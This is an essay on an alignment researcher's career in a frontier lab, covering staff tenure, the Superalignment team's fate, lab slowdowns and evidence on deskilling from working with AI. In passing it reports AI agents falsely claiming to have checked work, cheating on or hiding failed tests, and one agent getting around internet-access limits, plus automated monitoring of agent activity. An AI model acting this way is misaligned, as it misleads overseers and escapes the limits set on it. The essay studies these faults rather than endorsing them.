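Suppose Marit took the lab job, and in spring 2033 she works on an alignment team of four. If the team had the same ratio of agent time to human time as OpenAI's researchers did in August 2026, it would direct about 12 agent-workdays a day. The number could be much higher by then, because a lab can run more agents even if they don't get any better.

**Choosing questions.** Marit's team learns that the newest model's replies to users sometimes include false claims to have checked something. She has to decide whether this is a new fault or a form of a known one, and whether it matters more than the other problems on the team's list. AI agents can survey the literature and suggest explanations. She needs technical depth to judge which explanations are plausible, and she needs her position at the lab to get access to unreleased models and internal records of their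 behavior.

**Designing measures.** No benchmark exists for this fault, so the agents have no score to improve. Marit spends part of Monday and all of Tuesday designing several tests from different sources, one of which she keeps hidden from the agents. She also looks for ways to pass the tests without fixing the fault. This work mostly takes technical depth, because she has to recognise the same fault in different forms. Supervisory skill helps her anticipate how agents will cheat.

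On Wednesday she divides the agents' work into tasks that take a few hours each. She checks during the day whether an agent has dropped a promising idea after one weak experiment, or is about to stop with most of its budget unused. Steering agents this way is almost entirely a supervisory skill.

**Checking results.** By Thursday there are 150 methods with scores, and the top score may be luck. Agents can rerun that method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results in one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Marit has to decide which results deserve a rerun, whether the training data is too similar to the tests, and whether a method has damaged an ability that nobody measured. She uses supervisory skill throughout and technical depth whenever something looks odd.

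She can't read everything. According to Mint, software monitoring Anthropic's agents in 2026 flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. That system looks for misbehaviour, not bad research, but a team checking research would also have to rely on software to decide what it reads.

**Deciding what to trust.** On Friday the team has to decide whether to put the fix into the next model. The tests lasted minutes, but customers will leave the model working alone for days. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only in long tasks, where each experiment is slow and expensive. No experiment will settle the question by Friday, so Marit has to make an argument, which is the conceptual part of her week.

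Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. People have to rely more on the process when they can't judge the work directly. Marit can look at how the agents that produced the work did on questions with known answers, and at whether there is any evidence that they hid something. She needs technical depth to make a case about the agents, and her position in the lab to get the people who run the training to listen.

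The hours in this table are invented, but the order of the tasks by time seems reasonable if checking is the bottleneck.

| Task | Hours a week | Main asset | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | 4 | Technical depth | Lab position |
| Designing measures | 10 | Technical depth | Supervisory skill |
| Steering the agents | 8 | Supervisory skill | |
| Checking results | 14 | Supervisory skill | Technical depth |
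| Deciding what to trust | 4 | Lab position | Technical depth |

Technical depth matters for 32 of the 40 hours, although it is the main asset for only 14. Lab position accounts for little of the week, but without it Marit wouldn't have the job, the unreleased model or the agents.

The mix of work would probably change over ten years even if AI didn't improve. Once Marit has built good tests for false claims of checking, agents can fix later versions of the fault without her, and she moves on to something nobody can measure yet. As the team ran out of faults that are easy to measure, it would spend more of its time designing measures and deciding what to trust. It would spend less on steering agents, which better software would also make easier. A researcher who was good at little besides steering would then have less to do each year, unless the number of agents grew faster than the tools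 for managing them improved.

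## What a lab position is worth after five or ten years

Marit's working week in 2033 depends on her still having her job, her team still existing and her employer still training some of the most capable models. If full automation came in early 2029, two years after she joined, all three conditions would probably hold. On a long timeline they have to hold for ten years or more, and each can fail separately.

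The position also improves in some ways while she waits. She gains seniority and her colleagues' trust, and she learns how the company makes decisions. She saves money, although much of it may be in the company's own shares.

### How quickly seniority comes

People gain seniority fastest at growing companies. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind, according to Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

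At Anthropic's growth rate, and ignoring people who leave, the staff would be more than six times as large two years after Marit joined, so she would have been there longer than 84% of her colleagues. At DeepMind's rate, she would need almost eight years to reach the same point. No company can grow by 152% a year for long, so someone joining in 2027 should expect slower growth. But at a fast-growing lab, most of the advantage of joining early comes in the first few years.

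Long service doesn't guarantee influence, either. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that labs place extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct automated research. That supports the bet, but the people in the article are already famous. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI in June. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, said he was going to Anthropic. A lab that hires a Nobel laureate is likely to give him more influence than some people who have worked there longer.

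There may also be fewer management jobs to grow into. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) found that engineering managers at twelve large technology companies now supervise about 12 engineers each, up 14% since 2019, while senior engineers without staff have taken on more responsibility. SignalFire also thinks frontier labs are coming to resemble those companies. As a senior employee in 2037, Marit may therefore direct more AI agents across a wider range of work but not manage a department of people.

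### How long people stay

The best public figures on tenure come from SignalFire (2025), an earlier edition of the same report. Among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

If people leave at a constant rate, the share who remain after *t* years is

(share after two years)^(*t*/2)

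If Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over each two-year period, about 33% (0.8⁵) would remain after ten years. The thirteen-year column is for full automation in early 2040.

| Lab | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 57% | 33% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 54% | 29% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 37% | 14% | 7% |

On these figures, position-first Marit would probably still be at her lab in early 2029, whichever of the three she joined, but would probably have left by 2040.

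The two-year retention figures are shaky. SignalFire took them from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves. They cover all staff, so alignment researchers may differ. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that Anthropic's figure is for people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small and new. SignalFire's 2026 edition has no update for individual labs, but it puts attrition among engineers at the large technology companies at about 9%. If that is a yearly rate, 83% would remain after two years and 39% after ten, so Anthropic's 80% looks fairly ordinary.

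A constant leaving rate is only a first guess, because some people are more likely to leave than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a lab's staff have a 95% chance of staying through any two years and the other half have a 65% chance. The lab keeps 80% over the first two years, as in SignalFire's data. But the leaving rate falls as the second group shrinks, and 44% of the original staff remain after ten years, instead of the 33% that a constant rate would give. Someone who knows she is in the first group should use a higher figure than the average.

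Labs pay partly in shares, which gives employees a reason to stay until they can sell. Anthropic has now filed the document that a US company needs before it sells shares to the public, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A listing could raise the rate of departures by making many long-serving employees rich enough to leave at about the same time.

A lab's fortunes matter too. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Slower hiring alone would lower that ratio, so it doesn't measure retention. A better check is the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its 2021 paper had 29 authors, and 13 had left by August 2026, so 55% had stayed for about five years. The constant-rate calculation gives 54%. The match is partly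 luck, since the authors were unusually sought-after and many had joined long before the paper. Meta's paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and only 3 remained at the company, according to TechRepublic.

Within a year, DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold authors who stayed, according to a *Financial Times* report that Nolan cites. Some moved to its Gemini models and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. A researcher can therefore stay at a lab for a decade without keeping the position she joined for.

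However, people who leave one lab often join another. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, 60% in total. If 20% of staff left each lab every two years and 60% of them moved to another lab, only 8% would leave frontier labs altogether in each two-year period. After ten years, about 66% would still be at a frontier lab, including the 33% still at their first employer. The 66% may be too high for alignment researchers, who have fewer openings, and the DeepMind figures come from a year of intense poaching.

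People also return to labs they have left. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the AI company she co-founded, this summer and was reportedly going back to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She was the fourth Thinking Machines founder to leave in a year.

A researcher can count on staying at some frontier lab much more than on staying at a particular one. But trust and knowledge of how a company makes decisions don't transfer well between labs. If Marit changed labs in 2034, she would have three years of standing at the new one by 2037, not ten.

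### What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the team that Jan Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then use vast computing power to scale it up and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

To align that first automated researcher, the team needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The four-year deadline fell in July 2027, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the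 time of the announcement.

The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The team got a much smaller allocation in the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

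The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever's case shows how quickly someone can lose influence inside a company. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, though one said it had existed from the beginning. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share.

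OpenAI announced Ilya Sutskever's departure in May 2024. Jan Leike resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then disbanded their Superalignment team and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they would keep raising the level of safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

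The two leaders kept their reputations and their skills. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. It's hard to separate their reputations from their skills, because both men had earned their reputations through years of technical research before the team existed. Marit would be more like one of the 25, who kept their jobs but no longer had the purpose they had joined for.

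Knowledge of how the company worked went out of date sooner. By early 2024 the team knew how OpenAI allocated chips and which executives to persuade. Kahn names two people involved in the refusals, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Both left OpenAI that September, so anyone who had spent a year winning them over had to start again. DeepMind had a similar change in leadership this August, when Demis Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Jeff Dean left Google the same month, after 27 years, to start a company.

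Savings also depended on the company. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing it.

One case can't show how often this happens, and this one involved a boardroom fight that few companies have. But it happened to the team whose plan was closest to Marit's, at a company that had publicly promised it resources. The team also failed early, when automated research was still years away and its use of scarce chips was hard to justify. On a long timeline, a team preparing for automation has to justify its chips in every budget round for a decade.

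### Whether the lab is still in front

The lab itself may fall behind. Ord thinks the leading companies could well be different if transformative AI arrives in 2035, perhaps because a bubble has burst and eliminated the first movers that spent too much. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote his essay. The technology could change that much again, and a company built around today's methods might not adapt.

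He also gives reasons why the United States might lose the lead. American limits on selling advanced chips to China may have encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to get good at it. China might also have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

A Forethought note compares three dates for fully automated AI R&D. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of the current American front-runners will very likely build the first transformative AI. If it comes by the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, but there is a substantial chance that China does. The current companies may also have lost their lead to rivals or to a government project, possibly after a brief "AI winter" in which progress and investment dry up. By 2045, Forethought puts China and the United States about level. Forethought calls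 the note rough and gives no odds for any particular company.

DeepMind lost its lead in recruitment within a few years. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but in 2025–26 it made 18.6%. An ambitious researcher in London might well have picked it in 2022 as the obvious place for a long bet. A position there still has value, because DeepMind remains a frontier lab with Google's money and chips behind it.

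Suppose, for illustration, that Marit gives her lab a 50% chance of still being a leader in 2037. If that were independent of whether she stayed, she would have about a 16% chance of still working there while the lab was a leader. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because people tend to stay at companies that are doing well.

Moving helps here too, since researchers can join the new leader when their lab falls behind. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. But this works only if the new leader will hire her. A Chinese company might not hire a foreign alignment researcher, and a government project would probably require security clearance, which could depend on her citizenship. Her career plan therefore suffers least if a commercial rival takes the lead, and most if the lead goes abroad or to a government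 project.

### A slowdown seen from inside

A deliberate slowdown might leave the same companies in front. Brief, partial slowdowns happened in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to each company's own posts. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

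The September pause covered evaluation and tool use, so it probably interrupted some safety work too. Researchers who direct AI agents need running agents, and a lab position gives them no advantage over outsiders if nobody is allowed to use the newest models. Supervisory skill would still have been useful with older models, and people could have caught up on reading results.

Safety teams did keep working. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team, lists a report from 9 October on unintended things Claude did during evaluations and inside the company, as well as an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. Incidents like these give alignment researchers real misbehaviour to study, and outsiders rarely see the records.

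The most visible insiders gained influence by leaving. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), he said people at Anthropic fully understood the stakes but had become locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

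*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's post came before those calls, but that doesn't prove it influenced the executives, who had also just been through a summer of security incidents.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the researcher who quit. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. So a senior insider could speak frankly without resigning. His statement is also a warning about the bet, since he holds roughly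 the kind of position Marit hopes to reach and doesn't think the company is clearly on track.

OpenAI had a worse autumn. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and said the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week. He often criticizes the labs, and the firings alone don't show who was right. He thinks Anthropic's safety culture is stronger than OpenAI's, though still inadequate.

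Robinson's case is the more informative for Marit. He had a senior safety job with access to the most important launches and concluded that he could do more from outside. As with Coxon, people listened to him partly because he had worked inside a lab. A lab position may therefore keep some value as credibility after it ends, though a person can resign in protest only once from each job.

It is unclear how a ten-year slowdown would affect the value of a lab position. If governments imposed it, labs would need people to show regulators that their models were safe, and long-serving safety staff would be well placed to do that. If companies agreed to it voluntarily, they could also abandon it. Mowshowitz reports that critics complain Anthropic has already dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responds by listing safety choices that required the company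 to give something up.

### Whether the job does harm

Some people who worry about AI think Marit shouldn't take the job. They argue that a frontier lab mainly produces research that makes AI more capable, and that safety work done there ends up contributing to this. Training models on human ratings, which began partly as alignment research, made chatbots good enough to sell. Using AI to supervise AI requires better AI, and a lab can use tests for dangerous abilities to learn how to improve those abilities. Safety work also gives a company a reason to tell itself and others that it can safely continue.

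Working at a lab may also change how people think. Staff hear the company's reasoning every day, their friends work there, and much of their wealth depends on its success. Someone who wants to slow things down has limited goodwill to draw on, and may keep saving it for a better moment. Someone who plans to raise the alarm at the critical time may not be senior enough to see the lab's most sensitive information.

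80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, lists lab jobs on its job board and has defended doing so against this criticism. It disagrees that technical safety research at these companies does more harm than good, and thinks a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best next step for some people. It also thinks a leading but careful lab could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. It accepts that slower progress on capabilities would be better, other things being equal, but argues that the line between safety and capabilities research is very fuzzy and that people have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety.

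The organisation doesn't claim that every lab job is good. It removed a prompt-engineering role from its job board after a critic complained, and it tells readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm. It says the answer varies by person and by role. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the judgement to applicants, who will struggle to assess an employer they haven't joined.

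Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra year before very powerful AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that Marit's work speeds up AI by one day. That speedup adds about 0.003 percentage points of risk, so her work does good overall only if her alignment research removes more than that. The critics think lab alignment research achieves almost nothing because its methods won't work on superintelligence, so they think the harm from even a one-day speedup outweighs the benefit. People who think the labs have a decent chance of solving the problem can easily believe that one good researcher removes more risk than a one-day speedup adds.

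Long timelines change both the harm and the benefit of a lab position. If Marit speeds up AI by a day every year, she speeds it up by ten days over ten years at a lab, a harm of about 0.03 points. The main benefit of the position-first plan comes at the end, when she would direct a large amount of AI labour, but the tenure figures make it unlikely that she will still be at her original lab by then. Her ordinary alignment work during those years is still useful, though, and a long timeline gives other people more time to use it.

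Her speed-up might matter less if the timeline is long because chips run short or the field needs a new idea. In that case, a slightly better model in 2028 might not bring the final date forward at all. The speed-up would do the most harm in a deliberate slowdown, when people are trying to use the extra years.

Long tenure strengthens the point about judgement, partly because of who stays. Suppose half of a safety team is deeply worried about the company's direction and leaves at 20% a year, while the other half is fairly comfortable and leaves at 5%. With no new hires, only about 15% of those remaining after ten years would come from the worried half, even if nobody changed their mind. Anyone still there in 2037 would be surrounded mostly by people who had found reasons to stay, and would find it harder to notice if her own reasons had become bad ones.

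The resignations of 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim, since some people plainly kept their judgement after working at these companies. But people whose judgement had bent wouldn't have resigned, so the number of public resignations doesn't show how many such people there are. Bent judgement is a modest worry for a two-year stay. If the position-first plan depends on staying ten years or more, though, the worry seems to me a better argument against the plan than the speed-up, which is probably small for most individual alignment researchers.

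## How long supervisory skill lasts and what it rests on

Suppose Marit is still at a frontier lab in 2037 and has spent ten years running AI agents. Only some of that experience accumulates, but the position-first plan assumes that it all does and that she is therefore far ahead of someone who started last year.

Supervisory skill has three parts. Model familiarity is knowledge of one model's habits and faults, such as giving up too early or hiding a failed test. Delegation is choosing and dividing up tasks for agents and organising the work. Research judgement is the ability to tell whether a result is right. Nobody seems to have measured how long the first two last, so the estimates for them here are guesses from indirect evidence.

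### Model familiarity

Familiarity with a particular model goes out of date fastest. In August 2025 the best Claude models were Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A year later Anthropic's automated researchers were running on Opus 4.8. By then, detailed knowledge of Opus 4's mistakes would have applied to a model that few colleagues still used.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab releases a new model every four months and each release makes 40% of what Marit knows about the old one useless. After a year, 22% of her original knowledge is still useful (0.6³), and after two years, less than 5%. She learns each new model as it arrives, but a colleague who joins in 2036 and spends a few months with the current model will know it about as well as she does.

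The 40% could be too high, because some faults, such as cheating on tests, persist from one model to the next. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol even shared most of their faults in the NeurIPS test. So knowing that agents tend to drop ideas after one weak experiment may help her for several years, until the labs train the habit away.

### Delegation

The best evidence on delegation comes from people who do it all day. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It also interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. It published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*.

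Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but they checked most of what it did. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

They also stepped in less often. Between February and August, the average number of human turns in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the tasks got harder. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21. With fewer chances to correct an agent along the way, a supervisor has to set up the task and judge the result more carefully.

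The staff had worked out rules for what to hand over. They gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. One person didn't bother using it for anything that would take less than ten minutes. The rule about checking should hold for as long as AI makes mistakes, because it depends on whether checking a piece of work takes less effort than doing it. People who manage other people use a version of it too. The ten-minute rule depends on how much explaining a model needs and may not last another year.

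Many staff called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target". Most kept high-level design for themselves, but the share of Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% in six months. Marit would have to redraw the boundary every few months, but the principles she uses to draw it could last her whole career.

Her skill could lose value even if she keeps it. Agents already choose a direction about as well as people on problems where results are scored, and if they also learn to divide work among themselves, a person who is good at dividing it will have less to offer.

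### The paradox of supervision

Research judgement is different because it mostly comes from doing research. Anthropic calls the resulting difficulty the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much.

A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest, and that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. A senior engineer said they could tell what a good answer looked like because they had learned to write software the hard way. They thought that if they had been using the model earlier in their career, it would have taken deliberate effort to keep improving and not just accept what it produced.

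Other staff described how the learning disappears when Claude goes straight to the problem. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works from reading it. The alignment equivalent might be reading hundreds of a model's answers to find out why a score looks odd, and noticing along the way that the test is badly designed.

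Not everyone at the company was worried. One employee said that AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas more quickly had helped them learn faster. Another said they were certainly getting worse at software engineering but that the skills "could come back if they ever needed to".

That second view is reasonable for some people. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of an ability the learner once had, and says that restoring the practice is, in principle, a straightforward remedy. An engineer with fifteen years of experience can probably rely on that. Marit has two years of experience, so she hasn't yet learned much of what she would need to recover. She also wouldn't notice a decline in her performance, since she would have no earlier peak to compare it with.

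One engineer objected that worrying about getting rusty wrongly assumes coding will one day go back to how it was. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but most now use languages that do it for them, and few miss doing it themselves.

The comparison depends on reliability. Programmers rarely check the output of a compiler, the software that turns their code into machine instructions, because it is almost always right. Anthropic's staff did check Claude's work. If agents become as dependable as compilers, the paradox disappears, along with most of the supervisor's job. If progress stalls before then, people still need the skill to check agents' work.

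The study has serious limitations, which Anthropic lists. About half the respondents answered posts on internal Slack channels. The rest came from teams that the researchers contacted directly, where 31% of people replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part, and none of them were anonymous to their employer, which sells Claude. Staff had to remember how they worked a year earlier, and they may have understood "fully delegate" differently from one another.

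The transcripts are more objective, but they show only how the mix of sessions changed, not how much work people did. All the data also predate most of the growth in automated research that Anthropic reported in 2026. The study is good evidence that skilled people worry about losing their judgement, but weak evidence that they are losing it.

### A trial of learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the worry in an experiment with 52 software developers who used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

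Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two programming tasks with the Trio library, and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. It didn't test writing code, which matters less for checking an AI's work.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI 67%. The 67% is probably a little high, because the paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and the summary's chart shows that group at around 65%. The difference is still large. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The true gap is uncertain because the study had so few people, and a rough calculation from the paper's figures puts it between 4 and 27 percentage points.

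The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total.

The largest difference in quiz scores was on finding errors. The typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors themselves. This result is worrying for a future supervisor, whose job consists largely of finding errors.

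They also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted most of them by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
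| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. So AI didn't stop people from learning when they used it to understand what they were doing.

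These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. If so, telling everyone else to ask such questions would help less than the table suggests.

### From one hour to ten years

Because assignment was random, access to AI probably caused the lower scores. But the study doesn't show that ten years of working with AI would leave Marit a worse researcher. The developers spent under an hour learning one library and took the quiz immediately afterwards. They received a flat $150 and had no reason to care about Trio the next day. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks to reduce learning even more, but they didn't test any.

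*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) has a definition that makes the gap in the evidence clear. Its "skilling effect" after *t* rounds of work comes to:

(unaided performance after *t* rounds with AI) − (unaided performance after *t* rounds without AI)

A negative result means working with AI has left people less skilled than they would have been without it. Shen and Tamkin measured something like this for a single session and got about −15 points. Marit needs the figure for ten years. Measuring it would take a comparison group of alignment researchers who spent the same decade working without AI, and a frontier lab is unlikely to employ any.

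The answer may depend on whether AI lets her do enough extra work to make up for learning less from each task. Quiz scores are a crude measure of how much a person learns from one task, since they partly reflect what people already knew. By that measure, AI users learned about 77% as much as people without AI (50 ÷ 65), so they would need 1.3 times as many tasks to learn the same amount. Anthropic's staff said AI raised their output by 50%, which would be enough. People who had the AI write everything learned 60% as much and would need almost 1.7 times as many tasks, but in the trial they worked only about 1.2 times as fast as people without AI.

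A team running dozens of agents in 2033 would get through far more tasks than that, so Marit might look at each task for only a few minutes. There is little evidence about how much people learn that way.

Other short experiments found similar results, with smaller effects when the design was better. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people work on fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. In the first experiment, the AI users solved 57% of the last three problems and the others 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly earlier on, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. When they fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people, the gap shrank, with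 the AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's later performance was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked the AI for help.

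*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's results while it was available but had no detectable effect on their skill later. It also warns that the trials on mathematics, reading and programming don't establish lasting skill loss.

### Losing a skill already learned

The longest studies of skill loss come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres.

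A study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. If AI caused the drop, it reduced experienced specialists' detection rate by about a fifth within months.

There are good reasons to doubt that it did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The colonoscopy study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, didn't fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

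A longer trial in Norway found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

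| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first period and the last. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed throughout. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, so the evidence for that group is weak.

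The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also probably had little to lose, because the AI hadn't been improving their results.

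That is encouraging for people who already have research judgement, but it is weaker evidence about Marit. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it started, and they all went on doing the procedure themselves with an AI marking the screen. A researcher who directs agents stops doing much of the work. The programming trial is the closer comparison for her because it tested whether people acquire a skill when they have AI from the beginning, although it was far shorter.

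Working with AI may also affect whether people trust their own judgement. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a physicist who always checks the AI but sometimes has self-doubt even when disagreeing with it. In a lab, such doubt could let a wrong result through even when the checker had spotted the error.

### Supervisory skill on each route to a long timeline

Supervisory skill probably stays valuable longest if AI progress stalls, because agents still need supervisors and research judgement becomes scarcer as fewer people learn research by hand. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while the same tools can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. Some senior staff at Anthropic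 had already noticed that juniors asked them fewer questions.

A stall would therefore favour people who already have good judgement when it begins and make it harder for everyone else to develop it. If Marit joins a lab in 2027 and spends her time steering agents, she could lack that judgement in 2033 despite six years of experience. She would be better off if she spent those years working out why results were wrong. Some Anthropic engineers try to do this by occasionally solving problems without Claude.

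If progress is slow throughout, Marit would have little to supervise beyond routine coding, and her familiarity with weak agents would be worth about as much as knowing any other software well. Doing more of the research herself would build the judgement she hadn't developed, though more slowly than a doctorate designed to teach it.

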